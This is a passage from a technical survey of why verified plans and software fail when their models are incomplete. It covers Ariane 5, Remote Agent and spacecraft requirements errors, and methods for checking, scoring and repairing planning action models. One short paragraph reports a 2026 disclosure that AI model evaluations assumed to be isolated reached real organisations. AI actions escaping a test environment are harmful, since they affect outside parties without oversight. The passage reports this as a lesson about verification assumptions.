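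Vanhoef and Piessens point out that the attack doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the attacker never learns the key and both parties are who they claim to be. The model described how the two devices agree on a key but not when they install it, so it couldn't represent installing the same key twice. An action model of the handshake would have had an "install key" action that lacked its most important effect.

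The failure here came from the model and from a specification that was too weak. The weakness was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so a device that followed the standard faithfully was likely to have it, and the programmers weren't to blame. The model used in the proof needed another line, but the need for it became obvious only after the attack.

### Spacecraft software

Spacecraft failures are well documented because space agencies investigate them thoroughly and publish the results. Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993) covers 387 software errors from Voyager and Galileo, two missions to the outer planets. Engineers found these errors during integration and system testing, before they caused any accidents. Among the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft, the most common causes were differences between the written requirements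 and what the system needed to work, and misunderstandings about how the software connects to the rest of the spacecraft.

This fits what Fonseca and colleagues found, and it's better evidence in one respect, because the software Lutz studied hadn't been verified. No proof had removed the errors in the code and left those in the assumptions, yet most of the dangerous mistakes still arose outside the programmers' own modules.

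The best-known flight of planning software is the Remote Agent experiment of May 1999, in which a program planned and carried out activities on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. The program had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis component called Livingstone. The developers checked it with unusual care. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) reports that researchers used *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a model can reach, on both the planner's model and Livingstone's. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Klaus Havelund and colleagues, 2000) describes model-checking part of the executive two years before the flight. This found five errors in how the executive's parallel tasks interacted, and the developers agreed that testing would not have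 found them.

In flight, the engine did not shut down as planned because the executive had got stuck. One of its tasks checked whether anything had changed, found that nothing had, and went to sleep until the next signal. But the signal had arrived between the check and the sleep, so the task kept waiting. Havelund and colleagues found that this was essentially the same mistake as one of the five, in a neighbouring part of the executive that they hadn't analysed. A second team quickly tracked it down with the same kind of tool, and Remote Agent went on to complete its tests.

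The cause was therefore the code, not the planner's model or the plan. Turning the engine off at that moment was not a mistake, but this was still a false acceptance. Action models are usually written on the assumption that the executive will carry out each action when its turn comes, and no amount of work on the spacecraft model would have revealed that this executive might not.

Developers of planners for space missions may also leave known constraints out of the model on purpose. Cesta and colleagues describe MrSPOCK, a program that makes long-term plans for the European probe Mars Express. Maintenance on the probe has to take place at least every five orbits but no more often than every two. This rule isn't in the planner's domain description, and separate software written for the mission enforces it. A validator that used only the domain description would accept a plan with ten orbits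 between maintenance windows. This is one reason Cesta and colleagues added further checks around the planner.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to a program reused from Ariane 4. The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On this flight the number was larger, so the conversion failed and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment before.

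The developers had checked the conversions and found seven variables that might cause an overflow. They protected four but not the other three, which they reasoned were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight, and the requirements for the navigation unit didn't include the new rocket's trajectory.

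The developers' reasoning wasn't a formal proof, but it had the same structure as the turnstile's. They concluded that the conversion would never overflow because of an assumption about how rockets fly. That assumption became false when somebody moved the unchanged software to a different rocket. One could also blame the code, since a few more lines of protection would have saved the rocket. But the developers left those lines out because of what they believed about the trajectory, so the mistaken belief came first. The results of the calculation were useful only before lift-off, so the program didn't need to run it in flight.

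In a more recent case, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that evaluations of its models, which it had assumed were isolated from the outside world, had reached real organisations. The problem was a false assumption that actions taken inside the test would have effects only there, rather than a failure of formal proof. A proof that such an evaluation was safe would have to include the isolation in $K$, so it could be flawless and still not apply to the network the model was using.

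### How often does this happen?

There seems to be no published figure for how often a plan that passes validation fails because of its model. The closest thing is a remark by the organisers of a workshop on checking planning systems. In *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) write that experience has shown most errors to be in domain models, and that the planning engine stays largely the same between applications while each application has its own model. They give no numbers, and the share of errors that are in models wouldn't show how often plans fail. A planning system with nine of its ten errors in the model may still produce a thousand good plans for every bad one.

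Individual cases don't show how often models are wrong, because people investigate a rocket that blows up and write very little about one that reaches orbit. Someone who read only about the failures would conclude that models are nearly always wrong, while someone who worked in a warehouse where a planner had directed the forklifts for years would conclude the opposite.

If a verified system's proof is correct, any bugs must lie in the proof's assumptions, so finding them there doesn't show whether such bugs are common or rare. Results that could have come out differently are more informative. Fonseca and colleagues could have found a protocol bug that a faulty proof had missed, and Csmith could have exposed bugs in the middle of CompCert, but neither happened.

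Estimating how often validated plans fail would require a record of every plan that passed validation in some setting, including those that worked, with a cause for each failure. Companies that run planners and monitor the planners' assumptions in operation may already have this data. The estimate would still apply only to that setting, just as the Ariane 4 software's good record applied only to flights of Ariane 4.

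## Checking a plan against a model known to be incomplete

Modellers usually know that their action models leave things out, and they often have some idea where. Whoever wrote the vaccine model might be sure about "load" but have doubts about "drive". An ordinary validator can't use this knowledge, because it treats every action description as complete. Several researchers have looked for ways to record these doubts and use them when checking a plan.

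Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, start from the idea that a complete and correct model exists somewhere, even if nobody has it. They call it $D_{\mathrm{true}}$. The modeller has a model $D$ that contains only part of it:

$$D \subseteq D_{\mathrm{true}}$$

So $D$ may omit preconditions and effects, but everything it lists is correct. Garland and Lesh also assume that the initial state is fully known and that no effects are conditional.

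Garland and Lesh drop the completeness assumption. Whether an action relies on or changes an unlisted fact stays unknown until the modeller settles it with a statement of one of these kinds:

- DoesNotRelyOn(*a*, *x*): action *a* has no precondition about *x*, whether that *x* is true or that it is false.
- DoesNotMakeTrue(*a*, *x*): action *a* does not make *x* true.
- DoesNotMakeFalse(*a*, *x*): action *a* does not make *x* false.

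CompletePreconditions(*a*) means that *a* relies on nothing beyond its listed preconditions, and CompleteEffects(*a*) means that *a* has no effects beyond those listed. The program accepts all these statements without checking them.

### Finding the risks in a plan

Garland and Lesh call each way in which an incomplete model could make a plan fail a *risk*, and they distinguish four kinds.

| Risk | Meaning |
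|---|---|
| Open precondition | An action might have an unlisted precondition that is false when its turn comes |
| Possible clobber | An action might have an unlisted effect that undoes a fact needed later |
| False precondition | A listed precondition will be false, according to $D$ |
| Hypothesised effect | The plan relies on an effect that $D$ doesn't list |

The only risks in a plan that is valid in the model are open preconditions and possible clobbers. The other risks occur only in plans that should fail according to $D$ and could work only if $D$ is missing something. For example, a plan to drive through a locked gate might work if the store's staff unlock the gate whenever the robot loads a crate. The plan would then depend on a hypothesised effect of "load".

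To find the risks in a valid plan, a program works backwards from the goal, keeping a list of facts that the rest of the plan needs. At each action, it crosses off the facts that the action supplies. Unless the modeller's statements rule them out, it then reports a possible clobber for each fact still on the list and an open precondition for the action. Finally, it adds the action's preconditions to the list and moves back one step. For a plan of *n* actions and a model with *m* literals (a literal is a fact or its negation), this takes time proportional to *n* × *m*.

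On the vaccine plan, with no completeness statements, the pass gives the following results.

| Action | Needed later but not supplied by this action | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unload | crate cold | 1 open precondition, 1 possible clobber |
| Drive | crate cold, holding | 1 open precondition, 2 possible clobbers |
| Load | crate cold, robot at store | 1 open precondition, 2 possible clobbers |

That makes three open preconditions and five possible clobbers. One of the clobbers is that "drive" might undo "crate cold", which happens when the cooling unit loses power. The locked gate is also among the risks, but it is covered only by the open precondition for "drive", which means that driving might require something else. The pass cannot identify the gate specifically.

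### Two theorems

Garland and Lesh prove that if a plan achieves its goal according to $D$ and has no risks, it also achieves the goal according to $D_{\mathrm{true}}$. The proof goes through the plan from the beginning. The first action's listed preconditions hold in the initial state. Any unlisted ones also hold, since otherwise there would be an open precondition, so the action works. The second action could then fail only if the first had undone one of its preconditions. The pass would have reported a possible clobber if that precondition was listed, or an open precondition if it was unlisted. The same reasoning applies to each later action and to the goal.

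A plan with risks won't necessarily fail, since the model may be complete after all. A risk is *critical*, roughly, if it threatens a fact for which the plan has only one source. The other theorem is that if a plan has a critical risk, it fails in at least one model that contains everything in $D$ and agrees with all the modeller's statements. All eight risks in the vaccine plan are critical, because the plan has only one way of getting each fact it needs.

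Robertson (2012) points out in *Planning in Incomplete Domains* that this analysis considers faults one at a time. Suppose two robots each take a crate to the clinic by different roads, and one crate is enough. No single fault on either road is critical, because the other robot may still arrive. But both roads could be blocked on the same day, so a plan can fail even if it has no critical risks.

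The guarantee for plans without risks also depends on the modeller's statements being true. Suppose there is no gate, and the vaccine model's only error is that it leaves out the fact that driving cuts the power to the cooling unit. A modeller who wrongly believes that the unit runs on a battery writes DoesNotMakeFalse(drive, crate cold). This statement removes the only real warning from the pass's report, leaving seven false alarms.

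If the modeller then correctly rules out the other seven, the pass reports no risks. The theorem then implies that the plan can't fail, but the clinic still gets warm vaccine. The theorem is still correct, because it applies only if all the statements are true, and one of them is false.

The results can omit the locked gate even when nobody is wrong about a fact in the model. CompletePreconditions(drive) covers every fact in the true model, but a modeller can check only the facts they have thought of. The bare model has six facts. "Drive" requires one of them, and the modeller can truthfully say that it doesn't rely on any of the other five. If they then declare its preconditions complete, the warning disappears even though the gate is still locked.

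### Choosing plans by counting risks

Few plans will have no risks, so Garland and Lesh also use the number of risks to choose between plans. This can favour a plan with an extra step that restores a fact just before it is needed.

That isn't always an improvement. Suppose the clinic has a chiller, and we add a final step to the vaccine plan, "chill", which requires the crate to be at the clinic and makes it cold. The new plan has four open preconditions but only three possible clobbers, so its total falls from eight to seven. The pass no longer counts the chance that the crate warms up on the way, because the last step makes it cold again. Chilling the crate satisfies the goal as written, but it doesn't undo any damage the vaccine suffered while warm.

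To see whether counting helps in general, Garland and Lesh had a planner produce plans from $D$ and then tested them against $D_{\mathrm{true}}$. On the standard benchmark problems they tried first, even small differences between the two models often meant that almost none of the plans worked. They attributed this to the benchmarks being highly crafted, and concluded that the results didn't realistically represent a model that is incomplete but usable. They may be right, but the results may be quite realistic for a carefully designed model with one important line missing.

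Two experiments used randomly generated problems in which preconditions and delete effects were hidden at random, so that between 65% and 85% of plans would still succeed. One experiment involved choosing the order of seven actions, and the other involved choosing between two possible actions at each of ten steps.

| | Order of actions | Choice of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plans tested | 195,254 | 341,469 |
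| Average number of risks | 49.4 | 72.0 |
| Fewest risks in any plan | 42 | 55 |
| Success rate, all plans | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Success rate, half with fewest risks | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Success rate, tenth with fewest risks | 87.6% | 85.4% |

Counting risks clearly helped, and it took very little computation. But even the best plans had at least 42 risks, so the guarantee for plans without risks never applied. Garland and Lesh also hid facts at random, which suits a method that gives every possible omission equal weight. Real modellers are more likely to omit what they haven't thought of or don't understand, and a count of risks doesn't identify those omissions.

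### Robustness as a probability

A count of risks doesn't show how likely a plan is to work. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, by Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, replaces the count with a probability. The modeller lists an action's *possible* preconditions and effects as well as its definite ones, and weights each possible one by how likely they think it is to be real. The default weight is one half. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls, so "ball is light" is a possible precondition of picking up a ball.

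With *K* possible preconditions and effects, there are $2^K$ candidate models, one for every way of deciding which of them are real. The *robustness* of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the candidates in which it reaches the goal:

$$R(\pi) = \sum_{D_i \,:\, \pi \text{ succeeds in } D_i} \Pr(D_i)$$

Nguyen and colleagues work through a plan with two actions and three facts. The goal is $p_3$, and only $p_2$ is true at the start. The first action adds $p_2$ and $p_3$ but might require $p_1$, which is false. The second requires $p_2$, and it might add $p_3$ and might delete $p_1$. These three uncertainties give eight candidate models. Nothing needs $p_1$ after the second action, so we can pair the models that differ only in whether that action deletes it.

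| First action requires $p_1$? | Second action adds $p_3$? | Does the plan work? | Probability with equal weights | Probability if the first doubt has weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With equal weights, the robustness is 3/4. If the modeller thinks the first action very probably requires $p_1$ and changes that weight to 0.9, the robustness falls to 0.55.

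In the top row, the first action fails but the plan still works, because Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action with an unmet precondition does nothing and the robot carries on. They want planners to be able to add backup actions, which would be pointless if any failure ended the plan. An ordinary validator would reject the plan in that row. Under its stricter rule, the robustness would be 0.5 with equal weights and only 0.1 with the changed weight. The choice of rule therefore matters more here than the weight does, and a reader given only the final number can't tell which rule produced it.

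Trying again helps when a gripper slips at random, as in Kushmerick and colleagues' example of picking up a block. But a gripper that can't lift heavy balls will fail in the same way every time, so the backup has to be a different kind of action.

### The cost of an exact answer

Nguyen and colleagues prove that computing robustness is #P-complete, even when every candidate model is equally likely. Problems in #P involve counting solutions rather than just deciding whether one exists, and nobody knows a fast method for the #P-complete ones, which are the hardest. The quick backward pass avoids this difficulty because it only lists possible causes of failure and doesn't compute how often they would combine to stop the plan.

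The number of candidate models grows quickly if a modeller admits knowing very little. Suppose that, in the bare vaccine model, any of the six facts might be an unlisted precondition, add effect or delete effect of any of the three actions. Excluding those already listed, that makes 43 possibilities, which combine into nearly 9 trillion candidate models, none of which includes a gate.

Finding a robust plan is harder still. Nguyen and colleagues translated the task into a form that an existing probabilistic planner could handle and tried it on two sets of problems, with a limit of 15 minutes. In one, robots load heavy containers onto trucks. Robots from each manufacturer may turn out to be unable to lift them, with probability 0.7. Using robots from *k* manufacturers therefore works with probability

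$$1 - 0.7^k$$

With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a plan of 48 actions with robustness of at least 0.3. Finding a plan with robustness of at least 0.4 took about nine minutes, and that plan had 66 actions. It used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough, since $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. In the other set of tests, satellites take pictures with instruments that may be faulty. The planner ran out of time on one problem for which a good enough plan existed. None of these tests had more than 32 candidate models.

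The formula also assumes that faults in different manufacturers' robots are independent. If both makers buy their grippers from the same supplier, two robots may be no better than one, in which case the true figure is 0.3 instead of 0.51. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in an earlier version of the paper, recognise that modellers may want to link doubts in this way and say that their approach could allow it, but they assume independence to keep the explanation simple. Ignoring such links makes the check too cautious in a robust Markov decision process, but here it can make a plan look safer than it is.

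In *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) report that the translation seems to work only for small problems. Their newer planner, PISA, uses the robustness measure directly to guide its search and can handle much larger problems. In most of their tests, it found better plans than a leading rival planner, and found them faster. An extended version also uses records of plans that worked in the past.

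### Planning around the gaps

*Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains* (Weber, 2012) describes DeFault, a planner Weber developed with Daniel Bryce. DeFault uses the same lists of possible preconditions and effects, without weights, and tries to find plans that fail in as few candidate models as possible.

As DeFault builds a plan, it labels each fact with the combinations of omissions that would prevent the plan from achieving it. Some combinations contain more than one omission. For example, the model may omit that loading a crate closes the store's door and that driving requires the door to be open. Either omission alone would be harmless, but together they would stop the delivery. Counting these combinations takes much less computation than counting the candidate models, and DeFault can save more time by ignoring all but the smallest combinations.

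Weber compared several versions of DeFault with a version that ignores incompleteness. The version that counts only single omissions found the better plan 629 times and the worse one 155 times. But it solved only 1,075 problems within the time limit, while the version that ignores incompleteness solved 1,751. A general-purpose probabilistic planner given the task solved only 232.

Weber also tested an agent that carries out its plans and replans when something goes wrong. On longer problems, the agent tended to take fewer actions and replan less often if its planner allowed for incompleteness. Ignoring incompleteness could still be up to ten times faster overall on problems that took more than ten seconds, though it was slower in some difficult cases. Trying an action to see whether it works can make sense in a simulation, where a failure only wastes time, but it is riskier for a robot carrying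 vaccine.

### Varying the timing

A plan can also fail because its numbers are slightly off. For example, a plan with clock times may be valid only if the robot acts at exactly the right moments, which no robot can do. Fox and colleagues built a test for this into the validator VAL and describe it in *Exploration of the Robustness of Plans*. The test shifts the time of every action by a small random amount, then validates the altered plan in the usual way. They call this shifting "juddering". By default, the test does this a thousand times and reports how many of the altered plans were valid.

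In one example, a plan has to act at nine turning points of a fluctuating temperature. When each action could move by up to 4 time units, 122 out of 1,000 altered plans were valid. VAL also searched for the largest shift that the plan would reliably tolerate and found about 3.16 time units, which matches the exact answer of √10, or about 3.162. The two results are consistent. If shifts of up to 4 are equally likely, each action stays within 3.162 about 79% of the time, and all nine do so about 12% of the time.

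They also tested a plan for flying passengers between cities, which another planner had produced for the 2002 competition. The plan was valid as written, but when they varied its times by up to 0.001 units, only about 43% of the altered plans were valid. In one typical failure, the plane took off before a passenger had finished boarding.

This approach takes little computation, since each altered plan needs only an ordinary validation check. It also gives a statistical guarantee. If 59 altered plans in a row are valid, one can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all such plans would be. But the guarantee covers only the kind of variation being tested. In the temperature example, the actions moved but the temperature curve stayed the same. And if the model doesn't include tickets, juddering can't reveal that a passenger needs one.

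### Moving the assumption up a level

Each of these methods relaxes the completeness assumption, and each depends on a new assumption in its place.

| Method | What may be wrong | What must still be right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | Nothing that affects the plan | Everything the plan depends on |
| Garland and Lesh | The model may lack preconditions and effects | Everything listed, the initial state and the completeness statements |
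| Nguyen and colleagues, Weber | The possible preconditions and effects may or may not be real | Everything else, including the absence of any further possibilities |
| Fox and colleagues | Times may be off by a chosen margin | The rest of the model, and the margin |

Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that the real model is one of the candidates. Their method therefore requires a complete list of doubts about the actions' preconditions and effects, rather than the complete list of preconditions and effects that an ordinary validator needs. If a locked gate might make "drive" fail and nobody has listed that possibility, the plan can still fail in the world, and its robustness score won't account for the risk.

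A modeller could add a doubt about the list of doubts itself, but would have to justify its weight from outside the model. Like any allowance for unspecified problems, this doubt also wouldn't help distinguish between plans. The modeller can repeat this step, but must eventually rely on a list they haven't checked.

The result of a check depends heavily on what the method does when the modeller has written nothing. With no statements, Garland and Lesh's pass produces eight warnings about the vaccine plan. In the robustness method, if no possible preconditions or effects are listed, *K* is zero, so there is one candidate model and the plan gets a perfect robustness of 1. Robertson shows that the two notations can express the same things. But they differ in how much a modeller has to write, so a hurried or careless modeller gets too many warnings from the first method and none from the second.

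These methods are still useful. $D$ is more likely to be part of the true model than all of it, so an assumption of this kind will hold more often than the one it replaces. The experiments also show that plans chosen to account for incompleteness tend to work more often, though none were guaranteed to work.

Reviewers benefit mainly from having some of the assumptions in writing. The bare vaccine model leaves unstated the assumption that driving keeps the crate cold, which Garland and Lesh's notation records as DoesNotMakeFalse(drive, crate cold). A technician who has seen the cooling unit plugged into the store's wall could read that line and object without knowing anything about planning. The technician could object in the same way to a weight of 0.1 on the possibility that driving lets the crate warm up.

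For this to work, the lines have to be specific. The technician can test "driving doesn't warm the crate" against something they have seen. CompletePreconditions(drive), which means "driving requires nothing else", is also written down, but it covers every fact in a single line, so the technician would have to think of the gate themselves to test it.

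## Testing, repairing and learning action models

When the technician objects that driving does warm the crate, they are comparing one line of the model with something they have seen. People test a whole model the same way but more systematically. They carry out plans, record which ones work, and change the model where its predictions don't match the results. Programs can now do much of this revision, and some can learn a model from records of past actions alone.

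### What makes a model good enough

In *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (2015), McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati treat an action model as a formal specification of part of the world and ask which properties it should have. Their later paper, *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (2017), gives five, according to Bercher and colleagues: accuracy, consistency, completeness, adequacy and operationality.

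Accuracy and completeness matter most for false acceptances. Roughly, a model is accurate if its description of the world is true, and complete for its purpose if it includes everything that could affect the plans people will use it for. The vaccine model can leave out the robot's colour, and it could also leave out the gate if the robot never left the store.

A program can check some properties by reading the model alone, for example that no plan puts the robot in two places at once. It can't check accuracy or completeness this way, because the vaccine model's text is the same whether or not the road has a locked gate.

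Bercher and colleagues use an older four-level scale. An *initial* model has syntax errors, a *compilable* one can be parsed, a *runnable* one lets a planner solve at least some problems, and a *proven* one meets the needs of its application and is fit for production. The bare vaccine model is runnable, but whether it is proven depends on the road.

### Positive and negative plans

A plan with a known result is the most useful evidence about a model. A *positive plan* works in the world and a *negative plan* fails there, whether or not the model accepts it. Every false acceptance that somebody notices therefore supplies a negative plan.

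Suppose the vaccine robot loads the crate, tries to drive and stops at the gate. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that repairs models from such failures. The user supplies the plan and identifies the first action that failed, here "drive". The program then searches for the fewest preconditions and effects to add or remove to make the model consistent with the evidence.

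Just before "drive", the model's state is {robot at store, holding, crate cold}. The repaired model must still allow "load" but block "drive", and any one of seven single edits achieves this.

| Edit | What the repaired model claims |
|---|---|
| "Drive" requires the crate to be at the store | The robot can drive only while the crate is still in the store |
| "Drive" requires the crate to be at the clinic | The robot can drive only after the crate has arrived |
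| "Drive" requires the robot to be at the clinic | The robot has to be in two places at once |
| "Drive" requires the robot not to be at the store | The robot has to be at the store and away from it |
| "Drive" requires the robot not to be holding the crate | The robot can't drive with a crate |
| "Drive" requires the crate not to be cold | The robot can drive only if the crate is warm |
| "Load" deletes "robot at store" | Loading the crate takes the robot out of the store |

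All seven are wrong. A modeller would find most of them absurd, but might well accept that the robot can't drive with a crate, since some robots are too weak to carry a load.

Suppose the modeller adds the fact "gate unlocked" and records that it was false that day. This allows an eighth edit, which makes "drive" require the gate to be unlocked. It fits the evidence no better than the other seven. But the next day the gate is unlocked and the same three actions deliver the crate, which gives the program a positive plan. Nothing else has changed, so the first seven edits would still block "drive", and only the eighth fits the results from both days.

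If the failure happened on a Sunday and the model also includes the day of the week, "drive requires it not to be Sunday" explains the failure as well as "drive requires the gate to be open". To tell the two apart, someone has to try driving on a Sunday with the gate open or on a weekday with it locked.

Without the fact "gate unlocked", the program can't distinguish the two days. The same actions from the same initial state succeed on one day and fail on the other, and no set of edits to the model can account for both results. Lin and colleagues note that their program doesn't stop if no repair exists, so it would search forever. A person who noticed the contradiction could infer that the model lacks a relevant fact, provided both reports are correct and the world isn't behaving at random.

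The warm vaccine fits this method less well because the robot loaded, drove and unloaded successfully and missed only the goal, so there is no failed action to report. A modeller could work around this by adding a final action, "hand over", that requires the crate to be cold, and reporting that this action failed.

### Why programs look for the fewest edits

Lin, Grastien and Bercher point out in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* that, without some limit on editing, a program could make any plan valid by removing every precondition and giving the last action the whole goal as its effects. "Unload" would then make the crate cold and put it in the clinic, no matter where the robot was. A program could also reject every negative plan by making all actions impossible.

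Asking for the fewest edits rules out these absurd repairs and keeps most of what the modeller wrote. But the smallest repair needn't be the true one. Suppose the model does require an unlocked gate for "drive", and the gate starts locked, but the staff unlock it whenever the robot loads a crate. The usual delivery works, so it is a positive plan, yet the model rejects it. Two single edits fix this:

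- Remove "gate unlocked" from the preconditions of "drive".
- Add "gate unlocked" to the effects of "load".

If the program picks the first repair, it will remove one false rejection but create a false acceptance, because the model will also accept a plan in which the robot leaves without a crate and runs into the locked gate.

This is a general risk with positive plans. They can show that a model is too strict, so repairs based on them tend to loosen it. A missing precondition makes a model too lax, which a positive plan can't reveal. The vaccine robot's 300 successful deliveries are all valid in the bare model, so a repair program given only those deliveries would change nothing.

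### How a repair program works

Both papers use a method from fault diagnosis. For each plan that the model gets wrong, the program finds a set of edits, at least one of which must be made. For the failed delivery, this set includes the seven edits in the table and some that help only in combination with others. The program picks the smallest collection of edits that includes at least one from every set, applies it and tests all the plans again. If the model still gets a plan wrong, the program finds another set and repeats the process.

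A *hitting set* contains at least one member from every set, and finding the smallest can be hard. Suppose "drive" fails on three days, and on each of those days two of the facts that might matter are false.

| Day | False facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | gate unlocked, road clear |
| 2 | road clear, tyres inflated |
| 3 | tyres inflated, gate unlocked |

No single new precondition explains all three failures, but any two together do. This is obvious with three days, but with hundreds of days and facts, no known method of working this out is always fast.

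Lin and colleagues prove that any hitting set problem can be written as a list of failures of a single action. Finding the smallest repair is therefore at least as hard as finding the smallest hitting set.

### The cost of repair

The formal question is whether at most *k* edits can make a model agree with the evidence. If the evidence is a list of plans, this is *NP-complete*, which means it is among the hardest of the problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL to Express Which Solutions*, credit the result for positive plans to a 2021 paper by Lin and Bercher. That result holds even if the list contains only one plan. The result for negative plans comes from Lin and colleagues and holds even if every plan has only one action.

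The short proof is the list of edits. A program can check it in polynomial time by applying the edits and running an ordinary validator on each plan. Each check is fast, so the difficulty comes from the number of repairs to try. The bare vaccine model has three actions and six facts, and each action could gain or lose each fact as a positive precondition, a negative precondition, an add effect or a delete effect. That makes 72 possible edits and over $10^{21}$ ways of combining them. Only 2,628 of those combinations contain one or two edits, which helps to explain why models with few mistakes are often easy to repair.

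Sheng and Bercher also let the modeller describe patterns of plans instead of listing individual plans. For example, a warehouse modeller might require that a robot never picks up a second object before putting down the first. No finite list can express this rule, because infinitely many plans break it. Sheng and Bercher write the patterns in a version of *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens next, eventually or always. They consider four kinds of requirement.

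| Requirement | Plans listed one by one | Patterns with a length limit | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence with the pattern must work | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No sequence with the pattern may work | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Some sequence with the pattern must work | NP-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Every sequence that works must have the pattern | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

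"Works" here means valid in the repaired model. A problem is in *PSPACE* if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, and most researchers think that all three differ. $\Sigma_2^p$ appears in the table because a short pattern can describe exponentially many plans, so after guessing some edits, the program must also check that none of those plans is an exception.

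The bottom row, the most interesting one for plan validation, covers rules such as "every valid plan opens the gate before driving". Enforcing such a rule is PSPACE-complete even if no edits are allowed, because a program has to prove that no valid plan breaks it. Checking that one delivery plan opens the gate is quick, but checking every plan the model accepts is as hard as planning itself.

### Repair in practice

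People have built fast repair programs despite these worst cases. In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin and colleagues took correct models from 38 standard planning domains and inserted an error into 10%, 30% or 50% of the actions. They then used their program to repair each model so that it accepted one plan known to be correct. All but one of the 5,460 problems took less than half a second.

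Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026), in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, translate the repair task into constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. On a similar set of problems, the solver found a smallest repair for 4,648 of 4,655 within a minute, and 95% took less than a second. The older program solved 4,623 but was usually faster.

About a third of these problems needed no repair, because the inserted errors didn't affect the plan used as a test. Anyone who tested the model with that plan alone would have missed the errors.

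The solver did much better than earlier work when the test plan was only partly specified, for instance "drive some truck to the depot". With two-thirds of the details left open, it solved all 440 problems within 15 minutes, while the best complete version of the previous method solved 197. Partly specified test plans should be easier to write, since a modeller can focus on the parts that matter. So far the method handles only a single positive plan, and Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot expect negative plans to be harder to add.

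Speed doesn't show whether the repairs are right. In the experiment with 5,460 problems, about 73% of the suggested edits undid an inserted error. Lin and colleagues don't regard this figure as a measure of quality, because they could calculate it only by knowing which errors they had inserted. A real modeller doesn't know which errors a model contains, and can decide only whether they like a repair.

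The later experiment, which used negative plans, gives a better idea of how much evidence is needed. Lin and colleagues introduced errors into 15 models, making them too lax in some places and too strict in others. The results below are averages over the 15 models.

| Evidence | Edits that fixed an inserted error | Inserted errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive plans only | 70% | 26% |
| Positive and negative plans | 67% | 44% |

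Negative plans clearly helped the program find more errors. But even with both positive and negative plans, more than half of the inserted errors remained in the repaired models, although these models were consistent with every test plan. Some of those errors may never matter, but the test plans can't show which ones. Most repairs took less than 100 seconds.

The difference was larger in three models that Lin and colleagues damaged by hand, removing preconditions of the kind that cause problems for real robots, such as the requirement that a gripper be empty before it picks something up. The program found and fixed every error when it had negative plans. With positive plans alone, it found no errors in two of the three models, because every correct plan was still valid after the preconditions were removed.

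In these experiments, the researchers had the original, correct models, so they could use a planner to find negative plans, meaning plans that were valid in the damaged model but invalid in the original. Outside the laboratory, someone has to find negative plans by trying things. Bercher and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Sreedharan and Katz that starts with a deliberately optimistic model, generates a varied set of plans and runs them in a simulator. After each failure, the method adds a precondition or removes an effect. The simulator is also a model, so it will include a locked gate only if its programmers added one.

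### When the model lacks the right word

Most repair programs can only rearrange the facts they are given. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) covers models that lack a fact altogether. In its example, a robot delivers objects from a 3D printer to a human worker. A freshly printed object is hot and needs coolant before delivery, but the robot's model doesn't include temperature, so the robot would hand over the object while it is still hot.

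A human teacher shows the robot how to do a job by applying coolant and then delivering the object. According to the robot's model, delivery alone would achieve the goal, so the coolant is unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues assume that the teacher never takes an unnecessary step. Under that assumption, the extra step is evidence that the model is incomplete, so the program adds a new fact that applying coolant changes and delivery depends on. The program can't determine that this fact is about temperature, only that adding it explains what the teacher did.

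The vaccine robot could learn about the gate in the same way by watching a driver phone the caretaker before every trip. It would conclude that phoning brings about a condition that driving requires. But if the driver phoned only to say good morning, the robot would add a precondition to its model that driving doesn't actually have.

A model can include any number of unseen facts and still explain the same demonstrations, so the number of possible models is unlimited. The program starts with one new fact and as few changes as possible, keeps every model it finds that fits, and then looks for a plan that works in as many of them as it can. In tests on standard planning problems and a simulated robot, this increased the share of plans that succeeded without much increase in plan cost.

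A missing fact can still go unnoticed if the teacher's plan is no longer than the robot's. For example, if the gate is already open, the driver drives through and there is nothing unusual to explain.

### Learning a model that is safe to use

A repair program starts with a model that may be too lax and tightens it after failures. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Roni Stern and Brendan Juba, 2017) describes a program that starts with a strict model and loosens it. For each action, the program initially requires everything that was true when the action first succeeded, and it drops a requirement only when a later example shows the action working without it.

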